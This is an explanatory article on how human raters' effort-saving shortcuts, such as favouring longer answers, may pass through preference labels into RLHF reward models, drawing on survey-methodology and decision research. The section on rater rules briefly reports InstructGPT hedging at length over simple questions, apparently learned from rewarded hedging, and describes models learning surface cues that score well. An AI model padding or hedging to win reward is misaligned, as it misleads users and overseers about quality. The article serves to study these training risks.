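# Raters' shortcut rules and what reward models learn from them

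## What are raters asked to do, and what does a reward model take from their answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI language model using people's judgements of its answers. Companies pay raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, to compare answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to score any answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. The method relies on each mark reflecting a judgement of the whole answer, but a rater who has spent hours on similar items may instead be picking whichever answer is longer.

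*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one such job, in which the rater chats with a model built by the AI company Anthropic. Suppose the rater asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, an example from the company's own guidance. The model gives one friendly answer that asks for more detail about the pets, and another that recommends a slow, supervised introduction and a vet if trouble persists. The rater uses a row of buttons to mark which answer is "more helpful and honest" and how strong the preference is. The conversation then continues from the chosen answer, and the rater makes about four such choices before it ends.

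A rating job looks like a web survey, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that a survey asks many different questions and ends when they run out, while a rating job asks much the same question about new material, and raters often continue until they choose to stop. Most of Anthropic's comparisons came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that pays by the task, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged quicker conversations. When the company first reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 raters had produced about 80% of the data. Each had supplied about 4% on average, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the data.

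### From choices to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage training process. OpenAI built the model, InstructGPT, from its earlier GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

In the first stage, raters write good answers and the language model learns to imitate them. In the second, raters rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and the reward model learns to predict which answer in a pair the rater preferred. In the third stage, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model limits this shift. The third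 stage uses no human labels, so the reward model takes the place of the raters.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If r(A) is the score of answer A and r(B) the score of answer B, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs in the data:

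loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the rater's choice. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training moves them closer together, with a push about 2.7 times as strong. If 100 raters judge this pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1, so training leaves the scores almost unchanged. The loss is the same whether those 73 raters read both answers closely and found A more accurate or noticed that A was longer, because the formula has no term for the reason behind a choice.

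Bai and colleagues checked how well such scores predict raters' choices. The share of correct predictions at each score gap closely followed the formula for a reward model they trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that the scores track what raters choose, but no evidence about how they chose, since a reward model could predict the choices of raters who simply picked the longer answer just as accurately.

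In a related test, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by unseen raters. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the raters. One person's quirk should matter less than a habit that many people share, although this test cannot distinguish a shared habit from a shared value.

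### What the record keeps

A preference label records which of two answers a rater preferred. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual form of a preference dataset, in which each entry contains a prompt, two answers, and a 0 or 1 indicating the preferred answer.

Raters often supply more than this. Anthropic's raters showed how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues used that information only to discard the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it before ranking the answers. They could also declare ties, which Ouyang and colleagues dropped when they trained the reward model. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course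 on RLHF, that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separate.

The loss also leaves out the rater's reasons, the time spent and the item's position in the session, and it usually doesn't distinguish between raters. Some of this information is available during rating, since a screenshot of OpenAI's rating tool shows a running clock and a page count. Survey researchers call such records paradata and use them to spot careless respondents, and Eckman and colleagues urge AI developers to keep them too. Without them, a rater who studied two answers for four minutes and a rater who only glanced at the answers' length leave identical entries if they make the same choice. A second opinion would help, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one contractor's judgment because of cost.

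Published descriptions of annotation work are often incomplete. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers frequently reported the number of items and how they recruited annotators, but often left out training, pay, the handling of disagreements and the level of agreement between annotators. The omissions were worst in studies that used people to evaluate models.

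### How much developers leave to the rater

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their raters different amounts of direction in 2022. OpenAI screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" in writing. A helpful answer, for instance, uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask and does not ramble. OpenAI also told raters how to handle conflicts between the criteria, and it changed the order of priority during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the final instructions, OpenAI told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and ended by telling them to use their best judgement.

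Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", in the words of Bai and colleagues. It selected people for the quality of their writing and conversation, without filtering them on the quality of their labels, and hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Anthropic still gave some guidance. It told raters that "lying isn't helpful", and on a separate page of expanded instructions it gave worked examples and warned them to treat any web link with great suspicion. Raters nevertheless often preferred answers with links that did not work, although a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to catch. Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to do much fact-checking.

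Agreement was modest in both projects. OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These figures come from different people judging different material, so they aren't evidence that fuller instructions work better. Disagreement isn't evidence of shortcuts in particular either, because hard items and honest differences of opinion also lower agreement, while raters who all followed the same crude rule would agree very often.

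Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that even OpenAI's longer instructions may leave a rater unsure whether to judge "helpful, truthful, and harmless" by company policy, a personal standard or the community's. Outsiders cannot check what raters were told for most commercial systems. Lambert notes that labelling instructions normally stay within the laboratory and its supplier; OpenAI released its full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them.

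### Human ratings in 2026

Raters now supply one of several kinds of training signal. For mathematics and code, developers often use checkable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs a test. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent turn to rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses the answer on each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward. With AI feedback, a language model does the comparing. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example from Anthropic, human comparisons still taught the starting model to be helpful, but an AI applying written principles replaced raters in judging harmlessness. Coyne calls AI feedback a major new trend, and it costs much less than human labour.

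Human preferences are still used alongside these methods. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks that no program can check. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among its crowd workers' jobs, but gives no figures for how much of the training depends on their choices. The newer methods can also use preference data. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the model that writes the rubrics and the model that judges by them both learn by trying to reproduce existing preference labels, so a habit reflected in those labels could pass into a rubric even if no rater helped write the rubric.

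### From a rater's rule to a model's behaviour

A cue is an easily noticed feature of an answer, such as its length, a bulleted list or a confident tone, that may or may not indicate quality. A shortcut rule is a simple method that the rater devised, and that is not part of the instructions, for judging answers by one or a few cues. A considered judgement is the verdict the same rater would give after reading everything carefully and reflecting on what matters.

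A rule counts as a shortcut only if it comes from the rater and not from the instructions. An OpenAI rater who marked down a rambling answer was following the instructions, whereas one who always picked the longer answer would have been following a shortcut rule. Such a rule need not come from laziness, and it will often give the right result, because a longer answer to a hard question may well be better. It does harm when the cue it relies on, such as length, favors the worse answer.

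For a rater's private rule to change how an AI system behaves, four things have to happen:

1. The rater adopts the rule, perhaps partway through a long session.
2. The preference labels carry it, so that choices follow the cue even where a considered judgement would go the other way.
3. The reward model learns it and gives higher scores to answers that show the cue.
4. The language model, trained on those scores, acts on it and produces more of the cue.

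The chain can break at any point. Raters may use different rules that cancel out, or the data may contain enough careful choices to outweigh the careless ones. InstructGPT offers a suggestive precedent for the later steps. It sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that the raters had tended to reward hedging and that the reward model had learned this. They did not test the explanation, and the habit began with an instruction rather than the raters' own rule, but the route from a surface feature to a model's behaviour is the same.

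The first link is harder to see because it happens in the rater's head and the usual records don't capture it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not express a settled preference, which would make it easier for a cue to determine the rating. How repetitive labelling affects preferences is a separate question, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists as open. Survey researchers have for decades studied a related effect called satisficing, in which people settle for a good enough answer instead of doing the full mental work.

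## How do people save effort when they answer many questions?

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied it to surveys, which often require a lot of thought and offer little in return. They suggested that many people begin an interview willing to help, soon feel they have done enough, and then grow tired or impatient.

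### The steps of a careful answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes answering an attitude question as a four-stage process. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call the stages comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping, and note that people may go back to an earlier stage.

Suppose a survey asks how often someone saw a doctor last year. The respondent has to decide whether a dentist counts (comprehension), remember the visits (retrieval), add them up (integration) and find the box that matches the total (mapping). A hurried respondent can cut any of these steps short. People tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the term. They may remember only the most recent visits, guess the total, and tick the first box that looks about right.

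A rater comparing two answers about introducing a dog to a cat reads the question and both answers, recalls what makes pet advice good, weighs the friendlier answer against the more cautious one, and chooses one. A rater who judges by length can skip nearly all of this and still make a choice.

Krosnick set out the full theory of survey satisficing in *Applied Cognitive Psychology* in 1991, distinguishing a weak form from a strong one. In weak satisficing, the respondent takes all four steps but with less care, and may accept the first reasonable option or agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and integration and looks for an answer that will seem acceptable. Examples include endorsing the status quo, giving every item in a list the same rating, saying "don't know" and choosing at random. In a reward model's training data, random choices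 add noise that tends to average out over many labels, but a steady preference for one kind of answer does not.

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* explains that, in theory, satisficing depends on the difficulty of the question and on the respondent's ability and motivation. Consistent with this, Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found that people rounded their answers more when the question was hard, and that rounding was more common among people with low ability or low motivation. Consulting financial records, which makes the task easier, reduced rounding. However, rounding is an imperfect sign of satisficing, because a round number may be the most precise answer a person can give.

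### Habits that need no learning

Psychologists noticed some of these habits long before they had a theory of satisficing. In 1946 Lee Cronbach described response sets, tendencies that lead people to answer a test item differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. The best known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

*Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports a test by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser of acquiescence, a bias towards agreeing with statements. One statement blamed crime more on individuals than on social conditions, and another reversed the two. Without this bias, the share who agreed with the first should have equalled the share who disagreed with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Kalton and Schuman add that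 most psychologists then thought acquiescence unimportant in psychological tests, although it could still matter in surveys.

Straightlining means giving the same response to every question in a set. In 1980 the General Social Survey, a national interview survey of American adults, asked about a third of its respondents to rate the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Krosnick and Alwin found that almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Less-educated people varied their ratings less, as the theory predicts. Parents varied theirs no more than people without children, although Krosnick and Alwin had expected parents to care more about the subject and so take more trouble.

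Someone who sincerely believes that every quality is extremely important will also give 13 identical ratings, and Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that their measure of satisficing is crude. They still show how much people who barely differentiate between qualities can affect a result. Across the whole sample, valuing self-direction in children was barely correlated with valuing conformity (−0.12). As they removed the people who differentiated least, the correlation strengthened to as much as −0.47, closer to what researchers find when they make people rank the qualities. Some of this change may be arithmetic, since people who rate everything alike make any two ratings look more similar.

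*Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* finds that quick, "good enough" answers can raise the statistics researchers use to judge a questionnaire. For example, someone who ticks the same box throughout gives perfectly consistent answers, which can make the questionnaire look more reliable.

A rater forced to choose between two AI answers can't score them equally, but can still habitually pick whichever comes first. Krosnick and Alwin studied this kind of response-order effect in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987). In the 1984 General Social Survey, respondents picked the three most desirable qualities from a list of 13, which two-thirds saw in the usual order and one-third saw reversed. 65.7% of respondents chose honesty when it was third on the list, but 48.4% chose it when it was eleventh. The share choosing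 good manners dropped from 26.4% when it was first to 10.1% when it was last.

The effect was generally stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. The survey did not assign people to the two lists entirely at random, and the group that saw the usual order was better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this difference made the effect look smaller than it was.

Two other results from the experiment limit what this shortcut can explain. When respondents then chose the three least important qualities, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because they now knew the list and had fewer items to consider, which suggests that practice can weaken a shortcut. The same underlying contrast between self-direction and conformity also appeared in both groups, so people's values influenced their answers even when position did too.

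Question-order effects are harder to attribute to saving effort. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, and whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. Figures in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* imply that about 57% would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, and about 76% when it came second. People who have just said that American reporters should be admitted may feel that it is only fair to admit Communist reporters too. They could be thinking harder about the second question than they otherwise would, so an order effect alone is not evidence of satisficing.

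These effects are also hard to predict. Kalton and Schuman note that many experiments found no effect, even between closely related questions. An effect between two questions about abortion seemed to disappear when unrelated questions were placed between them, although this result needed replication. Rating jobs rarely have such breaks, since each item resembles the one before.

### What changes as the questions continue

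Acquiescence and a preference for the first option can appear on the first question, but a rule that develops partway through a task should change people's answers as the task goes on. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite a 2009 study by Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak as evidence that shortcuts become more common as surveys get longer.

An older experiment on British readership surveys shows why such a change is hard to interpret. William Belson had respondents go through a long list of newspapers and magazines and report which they had looked at, and he varied the order in which the different types appeared. According to Kalton and Schuman, reported readership of weekly publications was only three-quarters as high when they came last as when they came first. Tired respondents may have searched their memories less thoroughly, or they may have decided to say no to get to the end, and the totals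 would look the same in either case.

### Learning to say no

Research on filter questions comes closer to separating these explanations. A filter question determines whether a respondent has to answer further questions on a topic. Suppose an interviewer asks, "Did you buy any shoes last month?" If the answer is yes, the interviewer asks how many pairs, what they cost and where they came from; otherwise, the interviewer moves on to coats.

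Surveys can arrange filter questions and their follow-ups in two ways. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each yes to a filter. In the grouped format, the interviewer asks a set of filters before any follow-ups. Respondents in the interleafed format can soon notice that each yes brings more work, while those in the grouped format have already answered the filters by the time the follow-ups begin.

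In experiments with questions about mental health, respondents said yes to fewer of the later filter questions when the format was interleafed, with follow-up questions placed right after each filter. They may have learned to say no, but they may also have wanted to avoid a sensitive subject. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, tested this by using mainly non-sensitive topics. The format still affected the answers, and the effect grew with the number of filters and was larger when the follow-up questions were more difficult. Both patterns are consistent with respondents learning that saying yes meant more work.

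However, fewer yeses don't necessarily mean worse answers. If a long run of yes-or-no questions encourages acquiescence, the grouped format collects too many yeses and the interleafed format is more accurate. Kreuter and colleagues could check whether some of the answers were true, and were surprised to find no evidence that grouping the filters made answers more accurate. Grouping also left more follow-up questions unanswered.

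Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested this more directly by linking answers from a telephone survey to high-quality administrative records. The records should contradict extra yeses in the grouped format if acquiescence caused the difference, and extra noes in the interleafed format if people were avoiding follow-ups. The results strongly supported avoidance and gave less support to acquiescence. They concluded that respondents learn that the filters trigger further questions and begin to answer no to escape them, but also found that this does not always happen.

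Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting, and it is the clearest survey example of a rule that people learn during a task. Nobody tells respondents to say no, and most have little reason to until they discover that a yes leads to more questions. The administrative records also show that the quicker answers were less accurate, which comparing early and late answers alone could not reveal. But because the evidence measures how often groups of people said yes, it doesn't show how many individuals adopted the rule, when they did so, or whether they knew they were following one.

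Interviewers, who are paid to repeat the same task, may also learn the rule. In a German survey, in-person interviewers paid for each completed case tended to record fewer yes answers to filter questions as they gained experience. Telephone interviewers, who earned an hourly wage and were supervised more closely, tended to record more with experience. The two groups differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pay, but it suggests that experience can make interviewers more or less careful depending on their working conditions.

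Grouping the filter questions keeps respondents from learning, as they answer them, that a yes leads to more questions. However, *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* found signs that grouping may increase the mental burden on respondents.

Motivated misreporting depends on one answer taking more effort than the other. An ordinary comparison gives raters no equivalent incentive, because choosing answer A usually takes the same single click as choosing answer B. A rating tool could create such an incentive by requiring a written explanation for every strong preference, which would make "slightly better" the easiest verdict. In an ordinary comparison, most of the effort raters could save is in reading. A rule learned to save that effort would need a cue that is visible at a glance, such as length.

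### How rating work differs from a survey

At least one survey finding also applies to labelling. Survey respondents who can tick several options often tick the first one or two that seem reasonable and barely look at the rest, while separate yes-or-no questions encourage them to consider each option. In a 2023 experiment that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe, Christoph Kern and colleagues randomly assigned people to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language on either one screen or two. People using two screens applied each label more often, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures.

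Another of Krosnick's shortcuts, answering "don't know", was rare in a labelling experiment. When researchers offered that option to half of their labelers, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Survey research can suggest which shortcuts to look for in rating work, but each one needs to be tested there separately.

Repeating a rating task gives people practice, which may make them more accurate and conscientious, and an easier task should lead to less satisficing. But repetition can also bore them, which should lead to more. It also makes a shortcut rule more useful. A survey respondent who finds a quick way to answer a question about driving can't use it on the next question, about crime, whereas a rater who decides that longer answers are usually better can apply that rule to the next hundred pairs. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered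 Data Collection for Machine Learning*, suggest that repetition can make annotation even more susceptible than surveys to problems such as satisficing. This prediction is reasonable, but survey data alone cannot confirm it.

Raters also usually judge something outside themselves, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out. This should prevent some errors, because they don't have to remember last year's doctor visits and have less reason to hide embarrassing facts. But reading two long answers takes time, while their length and layout are obvious at once, so raters should be more tempted to use such cues. They may also care less about a stranger's question than about their own lives. Lower motivation should increase satisficing, although the General Social Survey result for parents is a reason not to assume that personal relevance makes much difference.

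Preference labeling is more like answering a survey than many other kinds of annotation are. Deciding which answer is more helpful is closer to giving an opinion than to spotting a bicycle in a photograph. People often form opinions only when asked, which makes their judgments more sensitive to the surrounding questions.

Raters who can stop when they choose should take fewer shortcuts out of fatigue. But paying them per item encourages shortcuts, because a rater who halves the time spent on each comparison doubles their hourly earnings for as long as work is available. An hourly wage removes that incentive, though shortcuts still save mental effort.

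When raters can choose when to stop, careful ones may tire and leave early while those with a fast method carry on. Shortcuts would then be more common late in the data even if nobody had changed how they work. Researchers therefore have to compare the same people's early and late judgements to find out whether raters develop shortcut rules during a task.

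## Do raters settle on rules of their own partway through a task?

A rater could start a session by reading both answers in full and end it by picking whichever is longer. Psychologists have a detailed theory of how such a change might happen, and they have seen something like it in laboratory games about shares. Labelling studies also find that people's labels, speed and accuracy change as they work, but fatigue, practice or a shift in standards could explain those changes without a new rule.

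### Trading effort against accuracy

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) describe people as balancing effort against accuracy when they choose a decision strategy. *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* describes a computer simulation that estimated how much mental work each strategy needs and how closely its choices match those of an ideal decision-maker.

Suppose a rater can pick the better of two AI answers 85% of the time by reading both properly, which takes four minutes, or 65% of the time by comparing their lengths, which takes ten seconds. A rater who cares most about being right will read the answers, but one who earns a fixed sum per item and doubts that anyone will notice the lower accuracy has good reason to compare lengths.

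Time pressure makes people more likely to use shortcuts. In *When to use which heuristic*, Lieder and Griffiths describe a 1988 experiment by Payne, Bettman and Johnson in which people chose among four gambles and had to click to reveal each payoff and probability. When they had only 15 seconds, they spent more of their time on the payoffs for the most likely outcome. They did this without any feedback on their choices, so people can adopt a shortcut as soon as it suits the situation. A rater on a tight deadline might use one from the first item.

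Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, question the claim that weighing many cues takes more mental effort than relying on one. Even if they are right, a rater who judges responses by length still avoids the effort of reading them.

The best-known one-cue rule is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, illustrate with the question of which of two German cities is larger. A person using the rule goes through these steps:

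1. If only one of the cities is familiar, choose it.
2. If both are familiar, recall the cue that seems most reliable, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league.
3. If one city has a team and the other does not, choose the city with the team and stop.
4. If the cue doesn't separate them, try the next most reliable cue, and guess if none of them works.

The person considers one cue at a time and never adds the cues together. For example, a rater might compare the answers' lengths first, then the number of headings if the lengths are about equal, and guess if the heading counts match too.

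In a computer simulation, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that take-the-best matched or beat every competing method in both speed and accuracy, including multiple regression, a statistical technique that combines all the cues. Take-the-best works best when one cue is reliable enough to outweigh all the others combined, and it can fail badly when several weaker cues together should outweigh the strongest. A rater who uses length as a first cue is therefore relying on length to be a very good guide to quality.

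### Learning which strategy pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn by experience which strategy to use. Their theory, strategy selection learning, gives each strategy a running score q. The chance that a person uses a strategy is its share of the total score:

P(strategy i) = q(i) / (q(1) + q(2) + … + q(N))

After each choice, the payoff is added to the score of the strategy behind it. The scores begin at

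q(i) = payoff for a correct choice × w × b(i)

where b(i) is the person's initial leaning towards strategy i, and these leanings sum to 1. The number w determines how much experience it takes to change the person's mind.

Lieder and Griffiths describe an experiment in which two groups made 168 investment choices with feedback. Relying on the best cue, a strategy called take-the-best, worked better in one group's task, and weighing all the cues worked better in the other's. Over seven blocks of 24 choices, the first group's decisions became more consistent with take-the-best, while the second group's became less consistent with it and more consistent with weighing all the cues.

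Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, found similar learning in two experiments by other researchers. In the first, by Ben Newell and colleagues, 24 people made 180 choices between pairs of company shares. They earned 7 pence for each correct choice but paid 1 penny for each of the six cues they looked at. Anyone who bought all six could make at most a penny, while guessing without looking would earn 3.5 pence on average. Someone who worked out the costs in advance would have bought very few cues from the start, yet most participants at first preferred to weigh the evidence. By the end, take-the-best predicted the group's choices better.

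Rieskamp's average estimates for this experiment show how quickly people should change strategy under the theory. With a payoff of 7, a w of 18 and an initial leaning of 0.59 towards weighing the evidence, the starting scores are about 74 for weighing and 52 for take-the-best. Ten successful uses of take-the-best, with no further success for weighing, raise its score to 122 and its chance of use from 41% to 62%. Some of the change seen in the experiment may have had a simpler cause, because after 60 choices the experimenters told participants how the cues ranked, and participants learned fastest after that.

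The second experiment, by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, tested whether people give up a rule when it stops working. Participants made 80 choices among three shares and then another 80, which followed a different pattern for half of them. Among those who started with a task where one cue was enough, Rieskamp classified 79% as users of take-the-best. When the task changed so that weighing the cues worked better, only 27% of the people who had started with the one-cue task were weighing them. According to the theory, people persist because someone who nearly always uses one strategy rarely tries the other, and so has little chance to discover that it now works better.

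In the opposite direction, 65% of participants appeared to adopt take-the-best after the change. That figure depends on the classification method, since Bröder and Schiffer considered more ways of weighing cues and did not find this switch. Rieskamp also cautions that researchers cannot observe a strategy directly. They infer it from how well it predicts what a person looks at and chooses, and a different mental process could produce the same choices.

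The theory is harder to apply to rating because raters seldom find out whether a choice was right. If every accepted label earns the same payment whatever the method, the formula predicts no general drift towards shortcuts. Whichever strategy a rater happened to use early would gain score and be used more often, so each rater would tend to settle into a mixture of strategies. But some raters would drift towards a shortcut and others away from it, leaving average use the same. A general drift requires the shortcut to bring a larger reward, which it does if raters count the time they save as part of the reward. Raters could therefore learn to use a quick rule without learning anything about how accurate it is.

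People may also switch between strategies from one item to the next. Lieder and Griffiths had 120 online workers decide which of two companies should get a loan, in 30 cases where take-the-best and weighing the cues always disagreed. Each strategy was right half the time, so anyone who used only one would score about 50%. The workers chose correctly 64.6% of the time and showed no significant improvement over the session. They seem to have arrived with some sense of which problems suited which strategy, although a single more complex strategy could also explain the result. A rater might likewise choose by length when one answer is far longer and read carefully when the two look alike, which would make the length rule harder to spot than if the rater had switched to it completely.

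### Why separate raters might reach the same rule

A shortcut affects a reward model most when many raters share it, and raters who never meet could arrive at the same one. They see the same layout, so the same few features are easy to compare, whereas checking a factual claim may require knowledge that only some raters have. Raters who want to save time therefore have few convenient rules to choose from.

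Quality checks could also push raters towards the same rule. Suppose that in a conflict pair, where the cue favours one answer and the substance favours the other, 70% of raters choose the longer but worse answer. If a company scores each rater by agreement with a randomly chosen colleague, a rater who picks the longer answer will agree 70% of the time, and one who picks the better answer will agree 30% of the time. A careful rater who wants to keep the job then has a reason to predict what others will choose. Raters can easily coordinate on length because everyone can see which answer is longer.

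Checking raters against verdicts that experts reached carefully would have the opposite effect on this pair. Agreement checks therefore encourage shortcuts only when the comparison labels already reflect shortcuts, or when raters expect the labels to reflect them. This argument is based on incentives, and an experiment that varied the type of check would be needed to establish how strongly raters respond.

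### How labels change during a session

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct test of whether an item's position in a labelling job affects its label. The researchers analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 Americans, each of whom judged a batch of up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Both labels became less common from the first position to the last. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language. The researchers had assigned tweets to batches and positions at random, so differences between the tweets should not account for the decline.

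The decline remained when Beck and colleagues controlled for differences between raters, so it is unlikely to be explained by careful people leaving early. The raters labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language using five versions of the labelling screen, and the decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of screen and label. It was not significant for either label in the version where people judged all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language.

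These changes are smaller than the effect of splitting the two questions across two screens, which Beck and three colleagues measured at five to seven points in 2022.

The design does not show what caused the decline, because every rater who received a batch saw its tweets in the same order. Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be responsible, since every version of the screen required about the same amount of work, but they acknowledge that a failure of the randomisation could also have produced it. Reading dozens of offensive tweets might also have made the later ones seem mild by comparison. Raters would also have used the label less often if they had begun to count only tweets with slurs as hateful, but the analysis did not examine which features of the tweets went with the labels.

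A fall in "yes" labels may not carry over to preference ratings. A rater who becomes stricter about what counts as helpful will judge both answers in a pair more harshly and may still prefer the same one. Preferences change only if the rater starts to value different qualities or stops checking some of the qualities they used to check.

### Longer runs and faster work

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students completed a training batch and then seven main batches over about ten weeks. Agreement fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what random labelling gives. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds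 in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch.

The researchers also looked for "autopilot", meaning long runs of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was consistent for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly in the batches where agreement fell fastest.

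A rater can produce longer runs of the same label while still reading the tweets. If labels come in random order, the average run is about 1 / (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. The released dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 by chance alone. A rater who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85. Much of the increase could therefore come from raters using one label more often, whether because of carelessness, a changed idea of what "neutral" means or a different mix of tweets.

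Speed was a poor guide to quality. The students sped up most between the first and second main batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. The students also took about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they did not.

Agreement depended much more on when the students worked. It was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the students being in the same frame of mind. But the students spread later batches over more days as tests and deadlines arrived, so the effect of the delay is hard to separate from the effects of other changes during the project.

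The study included only three people, so it can suggest what to look for but not how common it is. The falling agreement is also evidence against the students having converged on the same shortcut rule, which should have made them agree more often as the project continued. Separate rules or inattention fit the decline better.

### When accuracy is measurable

When pictures have known answers, it is easier to tell whether a rater's changing labels are getting worse. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. Mou and colleagues found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between their first 100 pictures and their second 100. Other workers remained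 accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures did not cause the drop.

The individual records vary a great deal. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy between pictures 100 and 120 and then recovered completely, which looks more like a lapse of attention than a new way of working. Nine of the 18 workers had passed the dataset's attention checks, so a company relying on such checks would have missed half of these declines.

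Large declines were nevertheless rare, at 0.7% of workers. The task was short and easy, and seeing a cat in a picture takes only a moment, so a shortcut would save little work. Two long answers to a medical question would give a rater far more work to avoid. Accuracy also measures only how often a person is wrong. Telling whether they have started guessing or following a rule requires looking at which wrong answers they give.

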